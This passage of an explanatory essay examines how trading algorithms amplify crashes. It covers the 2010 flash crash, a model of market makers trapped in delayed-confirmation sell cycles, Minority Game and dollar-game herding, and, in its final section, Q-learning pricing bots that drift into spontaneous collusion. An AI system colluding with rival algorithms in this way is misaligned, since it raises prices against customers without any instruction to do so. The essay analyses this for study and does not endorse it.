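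High-frequency traders are a poor explanation for the start of the fall, since they were buying at the time. They better explain the extraordinary volume and part of the last plunge. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price dropped sharply as they sold. The drafts conclude that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The published version is more cautious, leaving out the hot-potato figures and stressing that the traders' pattern did not change. That finding is compatible with the drafts' conclusion, because the same trading pattern can do much more harm when the order book is empty.

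Delayed data may also have contributed to the crash. ForexLive (2010), summarising the official findings, reports that from 2:44 p.m. the New York Stock Exchange's quotes for 1,665 securities were 5 to 20 seconds late or more. The E-mini had already been falling for twelve minutes by then, so these delays cannot have started the crash. They could have made it worse for shares, because a market maker that sees prices from 20 seconds ago has good reason to stop quoting. The bots may have partly caused the delays. Clack and colleagues, drawing on Nanex's work, say that hot-potato trading created a surge of messages on systems that were already overloaded, as well as volume that falsely suggested there were plenty of buyers.

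In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel so that other traders see supply or demand that isn't real. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud the following year. According to the CFTC's complaint, on 6 May his program kept large sell orders just above the market price for more than two hours, until about 2:40 p.m. Bots that read the order book could have treated these orders as real selling and lowered their bids.

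Sarao's orders might help explain why buyers were already scarce when the sell program started. They don't explain the steepest part of the fall, which came after he had switched his program off. He had also used similar tactics on many other days without a crash. The study by Kirilenko and colleagues can't show whether his orders contributed, because its data contain only completed trades and successful spoof orders never become trades.

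CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said in *Crash Cart* (2010), a statement issued the day after the staff report, that there was "no one culprit". That seems right, although the causes were not equal. The fast bots would have had little to trade among themselves without a large, hurried seller, and the same sale would have met more buyers if the bots had not limited their inventory.

### From futures to shares

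The mutual fund company's program sold only E-minis, but share prices fell too. The main link between the two markets was arbitrage, which means buying something in one market and selling its near-equivalent in another where it costs more. If the E-mini falls to 1,100 while the shares in the index still trade at prices equivalent to 1,105, an arbitrageur can buy the future, sell the shares short and gain about 5 points, or $250 a contract, whether the index then rises or falls. The purchase supports the future's price a little, and the short sale pushes share prices down. Arbitrageurs can also sell SPY, a fund that holds the index's shares and trades like a share.

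The staff report says that arbitrageurs moved selling pressure into the share market in this way. The opportunistic traders bought a net 31,446 contracts, worth about $1.7 billion. To the extent that these traders were arbitrageurs, they would have sold a similar value of shares.

Shares in the index fell by widely varying percentages, whereas arbitrage alone would have pushed them down by similar amounts. The shares of all 30 companies in the Dow Jones Industrial Average reached their lows for the day between 2:45 and 2:47, but those lows ranged from 4% to 36% below their opening prices. Many of the worst prices came after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

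In these cases the shares had run out of buyers. Many private investors had left stop-loss orders, which become sell orders once a price falls to a chosen level. The first drop triggered these orders, which met few bids, so prices fell further and could trigger more. This is another dynamic coupling, and it is invisible until a price reaches the level that triggers it. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the arbitrage link between the E-mini and SPY may also have broken down. CME Group's figures loosely fit this. Between 2:50 and 2:55, SPY volume was 44% lower than in the previous five minutes, while E-mini volume was only 26% lower. If fewer firms were willing to trade on the price gap between the two, rising futures would have done less to pull share prices back up.

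### Prices that move together

High-frequency traders routinely do this kind of arbitrage. Gerig (2012), in *High-Frequency Trading Synchronizes Prices in Financial Markets*, studied how closely this arbitrage ties prices together. "Synchronised" here means that prices change at nearly the same moment, whatever the timing of the bots' own orders.

Gerig measured how far the price of one share moves, on average, in the seconds and minutes after a move in another. He compared one week in February of 2000, 2005 and 2010 for 35 large US companies. A share took several minutes to respond fully in 2000, about a minute in 2005 and less than ten seconds in 2010. For the 2010 week, he also had NASDAQ data that marked which trades involved high-frequency firms. These firms accounted for the overwhelming majority of the initial response among the 40 largest companies in that data.

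Across all 120 companies in the NASDAQ data, shares with more high-frequency trading moved more closely with the rest (a correlation of 0.80). This doesn't show that the trading caused the shares to move together, because firms that profit from keeping prices in line will choose shares that already move with others.

Gerig used a small model to work out the effects. Two shares each cost $50 and are equally likely to end the day at $51 or $49. Their final price changes have a correlation of 0.8, so they move in the same direction 90% of the time. One order arrives for each share, and it has a 75% chance of matching the share's final price change, as a buy if the price will rise or a sell if it will fall. Dealers trade each share at its expected final price, given what they know.

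If dealers in share 1 ignore share 2, a buy order tells them that share 1 will end at $51 with probability 0.75. They charge

0.75 × $51 + 0.25 × $49 = $50.50.

If they do watch share 2 and a buy order arrives there first, the chance that share 1 will rise goes up to

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

so its price moves to $50.40 before anyone has traded it. A buy order for share 1 then raises the chance to 0.875 and the price to $50.75. If the earlier order in share 2 was a sale, share 1 first drops to $49.60, and a buyer pays $50.125.

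The gap between the price a buyer pays and the final price, averaged over the possible orders and which one comes first, shrinks from 75 cents to about 70. A trader who always knows the final price earns about 47 cents per trade instead of 50, because the other share has already taught dealers part of what he knows. Investors without special information pay less to trade. This illustrates Gerig's first conclusion, that linking prices in normal times makes them more accurate and trading cheaper.

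Gerig also concludes that linked prices spread mistakes. In the same example, a sale of share 2 lowers its price by 50 cents and that of share 1 by 40. If the seller knew something, both new prices are more accurate than the old ones. If the seller was a fund that wanted insurance and had no view about either company, the fall in share 2's price is an error, and 80% of it has spread to share 1. Dealers can't tell which kind of seller they are trading with. When prices took minutes to respond, other traders had some time to correct a mistake before it spread, but by 2010 they had seconds. Gerig adds that if many investors share the same misconception, linking prices makes them less accurate overall.

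A firm can program its bots to stop trading when prices look wrong, but a bot has trouble telling a faulty price from a real but extreme event. If it keeps trading, it may spread the error to other markets, and if it stops, its bids disappear when sellers most need them. Both seem to have happened on 6 May, when arbitrage carried the fall out of the futures market and then buyers withdrew from individual shares. Gerig measured neither. His detailed data come from a week in late February 2010, ten weeks before the crash, so he has much stronger evidence for faster links than for their effects under stress.

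## A model of two market makers that set each other off

The published totals for 6 May 2010 don't show which bot sold to which. In *Dynamic Coupling and Market Instability*, Clack and colleagues modelled a market small enough for a reader to follow every order. Its market makers are simple programs with fixed rules. Each one is safe as long as the exchange reports its trades promptly. If the reports come late, two market makers can sell the same contracts back and forth forever.

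### The market maker's rule

Each market maker has an upper and a lower limit on its inventory, here 10 and −10 contracts. While its inventory is between the limits, the bot posts a bid and an ask and waits for someone to accept them. The size of its bid is

bid size = upper limit − 1 − inventory,

so a bot that holds nothing bids for 9 contracts, and one that holds 6 bids for 3. The ask is the mirror image, so a bot that holds 6 offers 15, which would take it to −9 if someone bought them all. Prices also depend on inventory. The more a bot holds, the lower it sets both its bid and its ask, which makes others more likely to buy from it than to sell to it.

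When its inventory reaches 10 contracts, the bot stops quoting and sends a market order to sell. When its inventory falls to −10, it stops quoting and sends a market order to buy. Clack and colleagues call this state "panic". In the example below, every panic order is for 10 contracts, enough to bring a bot holding up to 19 contracts back under its limit.

Orders last only one round of trading. Any unmatched part of an order then disappears, and the bot sends a new order in the next round.

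### Why one bot never panics, and how a delay changes this

Suppose a bot's inventory is I, somewhere between −9 and 9. The most it can buy in one round is its whole bid, 9 − I, which would bring its inventory to

I + (9 − I) = 9.

The most it can sell is its whole ask, I + 9, which would bring its inventory to

I − (I + 9) = −9.

Anything less leaves it in between. A bot that starts inside its limits therefore remains inside them after every round. If it starts with nothing, it never panics, whatever prices do and however much the other traders buy or sell.

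Panic can end in such a market, but the same arithmetic stops it from spreading. A bot already in panic can sell its neighbour only as much as the neighbour has bid for, and the neighbour never bids for more than it can safely hold.

All this assumes that the bot calculates its bid from its true inventory. In practice it uses a record, which it updates when the exchange confirms a trade. Suppose the confirmations start arriving late and the bot's program doesn't allow for this. The bot holds nothing, bids for 9 and buys 9. Its record still shows zero, so it bids for 9 again and buys 9 more. It now holds 18, and once both confirmations have arrived, it panics. Until then it could not distinguish a late confirmation from an order that found no match, because an unmatched order also produces no confirmation.

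UBS was acting as a market maker on 18 May 2012, when Facebook's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange. According to UBS (2012), Nasdaq took several hours to confirm the bank's orders, and in the meantime the bank's systems entered them again, more than once. Nasdaq eventually filled them all, which left UBS with far more shares than its clients had ordered and a loss of 349 million Swiss francs. The bank blamed Nasdaq, although its own programs had repeated the orders. The SEC (2013) found that a design limitation in Nasdaq's system had left more than 30,000 orders stuck for over two hours, and Nasdaq agreed to pay a $10 million penalty. Nothing in these accounts suggests a feedback loop. A program can overshoot on its own if it repeats orders while confirmations are delayed, but a cycle needs a second bot.

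### The twelve-step cycle

Under Clack and colleagues' rules, a very small disturbance can start the cycle. Bots A and B both start with no contracts, and confirmations of their trades arrive two steps late. An outside trader sells 5 contracts to A, then 5 more before A's record has changed. A now holds 10, and when its record catches up, it panics and tries to sell all 10. B bids for only 9, so A sells it 9. Neither bot's record has changed by the next round, so A sells B another 9. A has now sold 18 contracts and holds −8, while B holds 18. The outside trader plays no further part.

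The two bots then repeat the cycle that Clack and colleagues describe. They send orders on even-numbered steps, and the exchange matches those orders on odd-numbered steps.

| Step | Inventories on record (A, B) | Trade that follows | True inventories after it (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−8, 18) | B sells 10 to A | (2, 8) |
| 2 | (−8, 18) | B sells 10 to A | (12, −2) |
| 4 | (2, 8) | none | (12, −2) |
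| 6 | (12, −2) | A sells 10 to B | (2, 8) |
| 8 | (12, −2) | A sells 10 to B | (−8, 18) |
| 10 | (2, 8) | none | (−8, 18) |
| 12 | (−8, 18) | same as step 0 | (2, 8) |

B's sale at step 0 leaves A with 2 contracts and B with 8, both well inside their limits. The bots need no more trades, and with prompt confirmations they would stop there. But at step 2 B's record still shows 18, so B sells another 10, and A buys them because its record still shows −8. This second sale puts A over its limit. By step 6 A's record shows 12, and A sells too much to B, just as B did to A.

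The same twelve steps repeat forever, because the rules contain no randomness and at step 12 both inventories are the same as at step 0, with no confirmations outstanding. The loop gain over a full cycle is exactly 1 when measured in inventory instead of price.

The bots synchronise by taking turns, like the pendulums of Huygens's two clocks, which swung in opposite directions. B sells at steps 0 and 2 and A at steps 6 and 8, always six steps apart, although neither bot's rule refers to the other. Their inventories also mirror each other, but this is weaker evidence of synchronisation than it looks, because when two bots trade only with each other, every contract that one gains the other loses.

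### Losses and misleading volume

A market maker with a bid of $99 and an ask of $101 normally makes $2 on each contract it buys and sells. In panic, it sells into another trader's bid instead, and gets $99 for a contract that it could have offered at $101. If it bought that contract for $99, it earns nothing and still owes exchange fees. No market maker would choose to trade this way repeatedly, so Clack and colleagues see the cycle as an accident of how the two programs interact, with no economic motive behind it.

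Together, however, the two bots lose only a small amount in fees, because the buyer gains whatever the seller gives up on each trade. In each cycle, each bot panic-sells 20 contracts and buys 20 through its own waiting bids. A firm that watched only its bot's profits could be slow to notice the cycle.

Although 40 contracts change hands in every cycle, the bots' remaining bids never add up to more than 8 contracts once the panic sales have gone through. Other traders who see the volume may conclude that they could easily sell 40 contracts themselves. A program that sets its pace by trading volume, as the big seller of May 2010 did, would speed up in response and find almost nobody to sell to.

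### Four different bots and five identical ones

Real market makers differ from one another, and their orders reach the exchange at irregular times, either of which could disrupt such a regular pattern. Clack and colleagues therefore simulated four market makers with different limits and different rules for setting prices and order sizes. The simulation also randomised the sizes of their quotes, up to the safe maximum, and the sequence in which their messages arrived.

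All four market makers started inside their limits. An outside trader sold a fixed number of contracts in the first few steps and stopped once one market maker panicked. That market maker's sales drove the others into panic, and all four inventories kept swinging without further outside selling. The instability therefore doesn't depend on the programs being identical. The four still had important things in common, since they all panicked at a limit and received their confirmations late.

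Another simulation used five identical market makers, a delay of one step and random arrival times. Two began above their upper limit, two below their lower limit, and one with no contracts. For about 25 steps all five traded with one another, moving in and out of panic. Three of them then settled close to the upper limit. A bot that holds exactly one contract less than its limit places no bids, so the others can't push it over the limit unless an earlier purchase is still unconfirmed. The other two passed the same contracts back and forth for the remaining 75 steps.

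The three bots that settled did so because they stopped buying. A seller in this market would have found few bids except those from the two bots still in the cycle. The simulation began with four bots already in panic, so it shows what can happen after a severe disturbance but not how often one occurs.

### Which assumptions matter

The stability proof shows that the cycle can't happen without the delay. A delay does more harm to a bot that trades more often. If confirmations take a second, a bot that trades once a minute is unaffected, while one that trades every millisecond could send a thousand orders based on an outdated record. Short delays are also much more common than long ones, so Clack and colleagues expect fast traders to suffer most.

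To set each other off, the bots must also ignore their own unconfirmed orders. If B subtracted the 10 contracts it had just tried to sell, it would count 8 at step 2 instead of 18. It would send no second sale, and the pair would settle at (2, 8). Counting unconfirmed orders is an easy fix for panic sales, which nearly always go through when there are enough bids. It has a bigger drawback for ordinary quotes, because a bot that treats every unconfirmed bid as a purchase has to bid for fewer contracts while it waits.

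Some newer bots do keep track of their waiting orders. In *Resolving Latency and Inventory Risk in Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a market maker by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. They write that earlier programs of this kind overlooked delays and so could build up unwanted inventory. They trained their own bot with random delays of tens of milliseconds, and its inputs include a list of the orders it has submitted.

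Even so, this bot uses market orders to cut its inventory quickly when it exceeds a limit, so Clack and colleagues' panic rule is less artificial than it may seem. The bot may hold its full maximum when it predicts a strong price trend, but only half of that when it predicts a weak one, so a new forecast can put it over its limit without a trade. Jiang and colleagues tested the bot on recorded data for Chinese share-index contracts and found that it made more money than five other methods. But the traders in a recording can't react to the bot's orders, so this kind of test would not reveal a feedback loop with another bot.

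In the model's simplified order book, unfilled orders disappear after each round, so a bot never has an old bid waiting alongside a new one. On a real exchange, a message to cancel the old bid can arrive too late, and a seller can fill both. In this respect, the model makes a single bot look safer than it would be in practice.

The lack of other traders keeps the cycle going. Suppose an outside buyer takes the 10 contracts that B sells at step 0. A still holds −8 and B now holds 8. B's unnecessary sale at step 2 then leaves A with 2 and B with −2, which ends a cycle that would otherwise go on forever. Clack and colleagues accept that such loops are unlikely to cause major trouble in normal trading, when other trades far outnumber those inside the loop. They expect the loops to matter when a market is already breaking down and few other traders remain.

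Sudden crashes can happen without late confirmations or a panic rule. In *The deeds of speed*, a Bank of England staff working paper, Kårvik, Noss and colleagues (2018) modelled two market makers that only post limit orders and wait for others to trade with them. Three other traders send market orders. One buys when the price is below its estimate of fundamental value and sells when it is above, one follows recent price moves, and one trades at random. When all five act about equally often, prices stay fairly stable.

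Prices can crash when one market maker and the trend-follower act much more often than the other traders. A large random sale lowers the price, and the fast market maker lowers its quotes and posts fewer of them. The trend-follower sells into the fall, which makes the market maker retreat further. The price recovers only when the slower trader with a view of fundamental value gets its turn to buy. Speeding up only one of the two did not produce these crashes.

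Timing matters in both models. Clack and colleagues' bots act on old information about themselves, while in Kårvik and colleagues' Bank of England model, the trader that could stop the fall arrives late. The Bank of England model also leaves out any reaction by one market maker to the other's limit orders, so it can't be used to confirm or rule out a lock between two market makers.

They found that a five-minute trading halt made crashes rarer, which fits the idea that the five-second pause helped in May 2010. But they assumed that for five minutes after a halt, every kind of trader acts equally often. This assumption removes the difference in speed that causes crashes in their model, so it is unclear how much the halt itself reduces crashes.

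Traders can pass inventory around for other reasons. *A simultaneous trade model of the foreign exchange hot potato* (Lyons, 1997) describes currency dealers who dislike risk and receive customer orders that others generally can't see. They repeatedly pass unwanted inventory to one another. Repeated passing in trade records is therefore not enough to show that confirmations were late.

### From inventories to prices

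The weakest part of Clack and colleagues' argument is the step from swinging inventories to falling prices. In the twelve-step cycle, the buyer's bid is always larger than the panic sale. B sells 10 when A is bidding for 17, and A sells 10 when B is bidding for 11. So 40 contracts can change hands without any sale needing a lower-priced bid. Whether an inventory cycle moves the price depends on how many bids are waiting and at what prices.

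To summarise this, Clack and colleagues calculate a "net liquidity pressure" at each step:

market buys/(1 + waiting asks) − market sells/(1 + waiting bids).

If there are no market buys, a sale of 10 contracts gives −2 when the waiting bids total 4, and −0.1 when they total 99. Mostly negative values suggest a falling price, and mostly positive ones a rising price. The paper offers this as a rough guide for its own example and makes "no general claims" for it.

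They then ran two simulations of five different market makers trading only among themselves, with a delay of one step. In one, two bots started below their lower limit, and the price rose by about 50% in 500 steps, or roughly 100 milliseconds. In the other, two started above their upper limit, and the price fell by about 40% over the same period.

The size of the moves is a poor guide to real markets, though. The model's market makers set their quotes around the current mid price and have no estimate of what the contract is worth. After a fall, they quote around the lower price, and the model has no bargain hunters to buy. On CME, the safeguard that paused trading in May 2010 would probably have interrupted either run long before the end.

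Clack and colleagues also simulated the last three minutes of the 2010 fall, using 12 fast market makers and other traders. The simulated price roughly follows the real one. They took some inputs from public data, such as the fast traders' net inventory and the total volume, but had to assume or estimate others. With that much freedom in setting the inputs, several different mechanisms could probably produce a similar curve.

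The speed of the cycle is another reason for caution. If 500 steps last 100 milliseconds, one twelve-step cycle takes 2.4 milliseconds, and two bots with a limit of only 10 contracts would trade nearly 17,000 contracts a second. The 16 high-frequency accounts in the E-mini together traded about 1,900 a second at their busiest, even though they held much larger inventories. They can't have been running this cycle continuously at that speed, but slower or frequently interrupted cycles remain possible. To find them, an investigator would need to know when each account received its confirmations as well as when it traded. The investigator would then look for pairs that kept selling to each other after the first sale had brought both inside their limits.

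## Simulated traders who see only the price history

The market makers in Clack and colleagues' model prompted each other to trade by selling the same contracts back and forth. Bots can also crowd onto one side of a market without trading with each other, if they all choose their rules using the same past prices. Physicists have studied this with two simple games in which simulated traders know little more than whether the price recently rose or fell.

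### The Minority Game

The first game grew out of a puzzle by the economist Brian Arthur. A hundred people want to go to a bar with 60 seats, and all must decide at the same time. Any forecast they share will be wrong. If they all expect an empty bar, for example, they all go. *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (Challet and Zhang, 1997) turned this puzzle into the Minority Game. In every round, each of N agents (N is odd) picks one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Later papers treat the two sides as buying and selling. The price rises when more agents buy than sell, so the sellers win that round.

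An agent sees only the directions of the last m price moves. Each rise is recorded as 1 and each fall as 0, oldest first, so 010 means that the price fell, rose and fell again. The agent looks up this history in a table that lists "buy" or "sell" for every possible history. For m = 3 there are 8 histories and 2⁸ = 256 possible tables, and for m = 5 there are more than 4 billion possible tables.

Each agent randomly draws a few tables at the start, usually two, and keeps them. After each round, every table that would have picked the winning side gains a point, even if the agent didn't use it. The agent then uses its highest-scoring table.

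### Worse than tossing coins

If the N agents tossed coins instead, the gap between the number of buyers and sellers would have a variance of N, so with 101 agents a typical gap would be about 10. In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, Savit, Manuca and Riolo (1999) found that the variance in the Minority Game, divided by N, depends almost entirely on 2^m/N, the number of possible histories per agent.

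When this ratio is large, the agents do about as well as they would by tossing coins. At lower ratios they do better, because their choices partly offset one another and the gaps shrink. The gaps are smallest at a critical value of the ratio. *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents* (Challet, Marsili and Zecchina, 2000) calculates this value as 0.3374 for very large markets in which each agent has two tables.

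Below the critical value the gaps grow again, and at low enough ratios they are much larger than coin-tossing would produce, even though every agent is trying to avoid the crowd. The agents start to do worse than coin-tossers at a ratio somewhat below 0.3374. Savit and colleagues' 101 agents still beat the coin-tossers at m = 5, where the ratio is 32/101, or about 0.32. In the most crowded markets, doubling the number of agents doubles the typical gap, whereas with coin-tossers it would grow by only 41%.

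Savit and colleagues explain the large gaps by following one history through a game with many agents and a short memory. Suppose 1,001 agents have two tables each, and all the tables have equal scores. The first time 010 comes up, the agents split almost evenly, with a typical gap of about 32. If slightly more of them buy, selling wins and every table that sells after 010 gains a point. About a quarter of the agents have two tables that sell after 010, a quarter have two that buy, and half have one of each. When 010 comes up again, the agents with one of each all use the table that sells. About 750 agents then sell and 250 buy, so the gap grows from about 32, which arose by chance, to about 500.

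The price falls sharply and buying wins. The tables that buy after 010 gain a point, which makes the scores equal. The third time 010 occurs, the agents again split almost evenly.

This can happen even if the agents' tables differ, as long as they agree about the history that has just come up. The same public result then raises the score of every table that agrees. With a longer memory there are many more histories, and the results that followed the other histories have usually pushed an agent's two scores so far apart that one more point rarely changes which table is ahead. Consistent with this, *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (2013) reports that the large gaps also disappear if agents start with strong enough preferences between their tables. The gaps shrink if agents react less sharply to differences in score.

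### Where the feedback loop runs

The loop linking the agents can work without the real price history. The physicist Andrea Cavagna replaced the history with a random string that was the same for every agent. *Minority Games* (Yeung and Zhang, 2008) reports that this barely changed the size of the gaps.

The random string is a common driver, but it doesn't cause the crowding by itself, because agents with randomly drawn tables would split almost evenly in response to any string. The crowding comes from the scores, which still depend on which side won, and therefore on the agents' own choices. Finding that a group of bots responds to an outside signal therefore doesn't rule out feedback among them.

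Challet and colleagues point out that an agent wrongly scores its unused tables as if using them would have left the result unchanged. Suppose 51 of 101 agents buy and 50 sell. Selling wins, so a buyer's unused table gains a point if it called for selling. But if the buyer had used that table, 51 agents would have sold and selling would have lost. The error concerns only one agent in 101, but it makes every agent's unused tables look better than they are. *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* reports that the agents stop herding if they correct for it even slightly. A firm makes the same error when it tests a trading rule on recorded prices.

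### The dollar game

Being in the minority is a poor measure of a trader's success. Someone who buys now makes money if the price then rises, which often requires others to buy too. Andersen and Sornette (2003), in *The $-Game*, ran a Minority Game and also tracked the agents' wealth. The agent with the best score consistently did badly financially, while the agent with the worst score did relatively well.

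They therefore changed the scoring. Let a(t) be +1 if a table buys in round t and −1 if it sells, and let A(t) be the number of buyers minus the number of sellers. The Minority Game, in the version where the size of the gap counts, gives a table

−a(t) × A(t)

points. The dollar game gives it

a(t) × A(t + 1).

In the dollar game, buying now scores well if most agents buy in the next round. *Real payoffs and virtual trading in agent based market models* shows that this game resembles a minority game when price moves tend to reverse, and a game that rewards being in the majority when prices tend to keep moving in the same direction.

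When Andersen and Sornette let agents buy or sell without limit, the price always rose towards infinity or fell to zero within a few tens or hundreds of rounds. Suppose the last three moves were all rises, written 111, and each agent has two random tables. About three quarters of the agents have at least one table that buys after 111. If they use it, the price rises, the history is still 111, and the tables that buy gain more points. This "stubborn majority", as Andersen and Sornette call it, stays together because it keeps winning, whereas a crowd of that size in the Minority Game loses and breaks up.

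A simulated market maker takes the other side of every trade and pays for the majority's gains. No real market maker could do this for long, and real buyers run out of money. Andersen and Sornette also ran a version in which an agent could hold only one position at a time. An agent that had bought could not buy again, so agents that agreed with each other could not keep pushing the price up. The simulated prices then looked much like real ones, and the market maker usually made money.

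### Scores as strategy drift

No table ever changes in these runs. The agents change which tables they use, based on scores earned on prices that their own trades produced. This is a simple form of strategy drift. A firm does something similar if it keeps a library of trading rules and each day runs the one that did best on recent data. (Other learning programs learn only from their own private payoffs, without a public record that scores every rule.)

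In a crowded Minority Game the drift keeps reversing, because whenever selling after 010 gains a point, buying after 010 soon gains one too. In the dollar game the drift builds up. After twenty rises in a row, the tables that buy after 111 have gained points in almost every round, and resetting the price would not remove those points.

Challet and Zhang also regularly replaced the worst agent in a Minority Game with a copy of the best. When they sometimes swapped one of the copied tables for a new one, the gaps between the two sides shrank over time and then levelled off. When the copies were exact, the agents eventually all had the same tables, so the gaps became very large.

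### When the next price no longer matters

A table's action two rounds ahead is sometimes already certain. *Three Different Ways Synchronization Can Cause Contagion in Financial Markets* (Massad and Andersen, 2018) gives an example with m = 3. The first two columns here are the paper's table, and the other two follow from it.

| Last three moves | Action in the coming round | Possible next histories | Action in the round after |
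|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | buy | 000 or 001 | depends on the next move |
| 001 | sell | 010 or 011 | buy |
| 010 | buy | 100 or 101 | sell |
| 011 | buy | 110 or 111 | buy |
| 100 | sell | 000 or 001 | depends on the next move |
| 101 | sell | 010 or 011 | buy |
| 110 | buy | 100 or 101 | sell |
| 111 | buy | 110 or 111 | buy |

After the history 010, for example, an agent using this table buys. The oldest move then drops out and the next one joins at the end, so the new history is 100 if the price fell and 101 if it rose. The table's action is to sell after both, so the agent sells in the second round whatever the price did. The second action depends on the next move only after the histories 000 and 100.

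Andersen and Sornette call a table "decoupled" when the next price temporarily can't change its action in this way. "Fixed" is a less confusing word, because the agents are still coupled to one another. They all helped to make the earlier prices that determined which tables they now use.

If more than half of all the agents are using tables fixed on selling in that round, and they keep those tables, they will all sell and the price will have to fall, even if it rises in the meantime. But the coming round also changes the scores, so some agents might switch tables before they act.

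In *A Mechanism for Pockets of Predictability in Complex Adaptive Systems* (2005), Andersen and Sornette measured how often this happens. They counted a round only if the agents fixed on one side outnumbered those fixed on the other by more than half of all the agents, which means by at least 51 if there are 101 agents. If the agents used random tables, about a quarter would be fixed on buying and a quarter on selling, with a typical difference of around 7, so a difference of 51 would practically never occur. In a Minority Game with m = 3 and twelve tables per agent, it occurred in 17.5% of rounds. It never occurred when they randomised the tables in every round.

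Such moments were most common in crowded markets, even though a rise and a fall are equally likely there after any given price history over the long run. An observer would find no pattern in the averages, but could sometimes predict the price two rounds ahead by knowing which tables the agents were using.

### Tests on students

Nobody can see the rules a real trader follows, and the rules in a rival's bot are usually hidden too, so researchers tested the idea with simulated agents. They gave the agents random tables, fed them a price history produced by real people, and checked whether the agents' best tables became fixed in the same direction.

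In *Short and Long Term Investor Synchronization Caused by Decoupling*, Roszczynska-Kurasinska, Nowak and colleagues (2012) had eight groups of 11 students in Warsaw play the dollar game, with no limit on how much they could buy or sell. The students saw the last three or six price moves and their own results, but not what the others did. Six groups ended up buying round after round, and one ended up selling. The simulated agents' tables began to favour one side before the run of rises or falls was visible in the price. The eighth group never settled on one side, but at certain moments the simulations predicted its price move after next with 87% success.

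In four groups, the experimenters reversed the sign of a price change after a long run in one direction. For a simulated agent with m = 3, a false fall turns 111 into 110, which makes no difference if the agent's table tells it to buy after both. In two groups, most simulated agents were fixed at that moment, and the students carried on as before. In the other two, too few agents were fixed to allow a prediction. These results fit the theory, but they come from only two groups, and the students might have ignored one odd price change for some other reason.

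The students could also work out for themselves that they would all gain by pressing the same button. They risked little by trying, because a student who finished with a loss did not have to pay it, according to an earlier account of the project, *Detecting speculative bubbles created in experiments via decoupling in agent based models* (Roszczynska, Nowak and colleagues, 2008).

Bubbles can also form without fixed tables. In the 2012 simulations of the dollar game, fixed tables were present in only 57% of bubbles with m = 3 and 54% with m = 6. The study counted any m consecutive moves in the same direction as a bubble, and three in a row are common by chance.

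In *Heuristics in experiments with infinitely large strategy spaces*, Andersen and de Peretti (2020) used a slightly more realistic setting. Ten groups of ten people in Paris traded for 60 periods while reading real economic news. If all ten people in a group bought at once, the price rose by about 10%. Andersen and de Peretti predicted the next price move whenever the share of simulated tables fixed on buying differed from the share fixed on selling by more than 20 percentage points.

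| Group | Predictions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 100% |
| 2 | 27 | 70% |
| 3 | 23 | 57% |
| 4 | 20 | 65% |
| 6 | 8 | 63% |
| 7 and 8 | 2 | 50% |
| 5, 9 and 10 | 0 | – |

All the predictions in group 1 were correct, but the price there formed a clear bubble, and simply predicting that the trend would continue would probably have done about as well. In the other groups combined, 51 of 80 predictions (64%) were correct.

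All ten groups read the same news items, chosen to be neutral overall, but only some groups produced a bubble. Everyone in a group read the news at the same time, so it could have acted as a common driver, but it can't alone explain why the groups differed. That difference must have come from the people in each group or from how they reacted to one another's trades, and the experiment can't separate these two.

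### A test on the Nasdaq

Andersen and Sornette also tested their method on a real market by fitting ten simulated dollar games to 61 days of the Nasdaq Composite share index. They used the games to predict whether the index would rise or fall on each of the next 62 days. The predictions were right on 53% of all 62 days, on 67% of the 39 days when the simulated agents were more strongly fixed in one direction, and on 82% of the 17 days when this signal was stronger still.

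The improvement is in the direction the theory predicts, but 82% of 17 days is only 14 correct predictions. The paper lists results for ten cut-offs, and the success rate falls to 70% for the strongest 10 days and 67% for the strongest 6. The paper also doesn't compare the method with a simple rule, such as betting that the index will repeat its last move.

Even a reliable forecast would be weak evidence that real traders lock together in this way, because a large set of random tables fitted to past prices can pick up many kinds of regularity, including a slow response to news. The index also reflects trades of every kind, as the branching ratio does, so it can't identify a particular group of bots.

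## Learning algorithms whose errors line up

Unlike the simulated traders in the Minority Game and the dollar game, many learning programs find out what an action earns only by taking it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) showed that two such programs can stop competing for long periods, even if neither has any information about its rival. They call the mechanism "spontaneous coupling".

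### Q-learning

Their main example is Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps one number for each action, Q(a), which estimates what action a is worth. When it takes action a and receives a payoff r, it replaces Q(a) with

Q(a) + α × [r + γ × (highest current estimate) − Q(a)]

and leaves its other estimates alone. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one result moves the estimate. The number γ sets how much future payoffs count. If γ is 0, the estimate simply moves a fraction α of the way towards the latest payoff.

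In most rounds the program takes the action with the highest estimate. In a small share of rounds, ε, it chooses at random, because otherwise it might never correct a low estimate for an action that is actually good.

Q-learning finds the best response to an opponent that never changes its behaviour. Two Q-learners facing each other have no such guarantee, because each one's payoffs change as the other learns.

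### A cycle worked by hand

Suppose two market-making bots, A and B, each choose between a wide and a narrow spread in every round. A wide spread earns more per trade, but a bot with a narrow spread takes business from a rival with a wide one. Call the wide spread "cooperating" and the narrow one "competing". These are the payoffs, with A's first:

| | B cooperates | B competes |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
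| A competes | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Competing is the dominant action, meaning it earns a bot more whatever the other bot does (here, exactly 1 more). But both bots earn less when both compete than when both cooperate.

Let α be 0.1, γ be 0 and ε be 0.1. Half of the random choices match the action the bot would have taken anyway, so each bot takes its lower-rated action in 5% of rounds. Suppose both bots currently estimate cooperating at 1.90 and competing at 1.80, so both cooperate. Then A experiments, and neither bot experiments again for a while.

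| Round | A | B | Payoffs (A, B) | A's estimates afterwards (cooperate, compete) | B's estimates afterwards (cooperate, compete) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | competes | cooperates | 3, 0 | 1.90, 1.92 | 1.71, 1.80 |
| 2 | competes | competes | 1, 1 | 1.90, 1.83 | 1.71, 1.72 |
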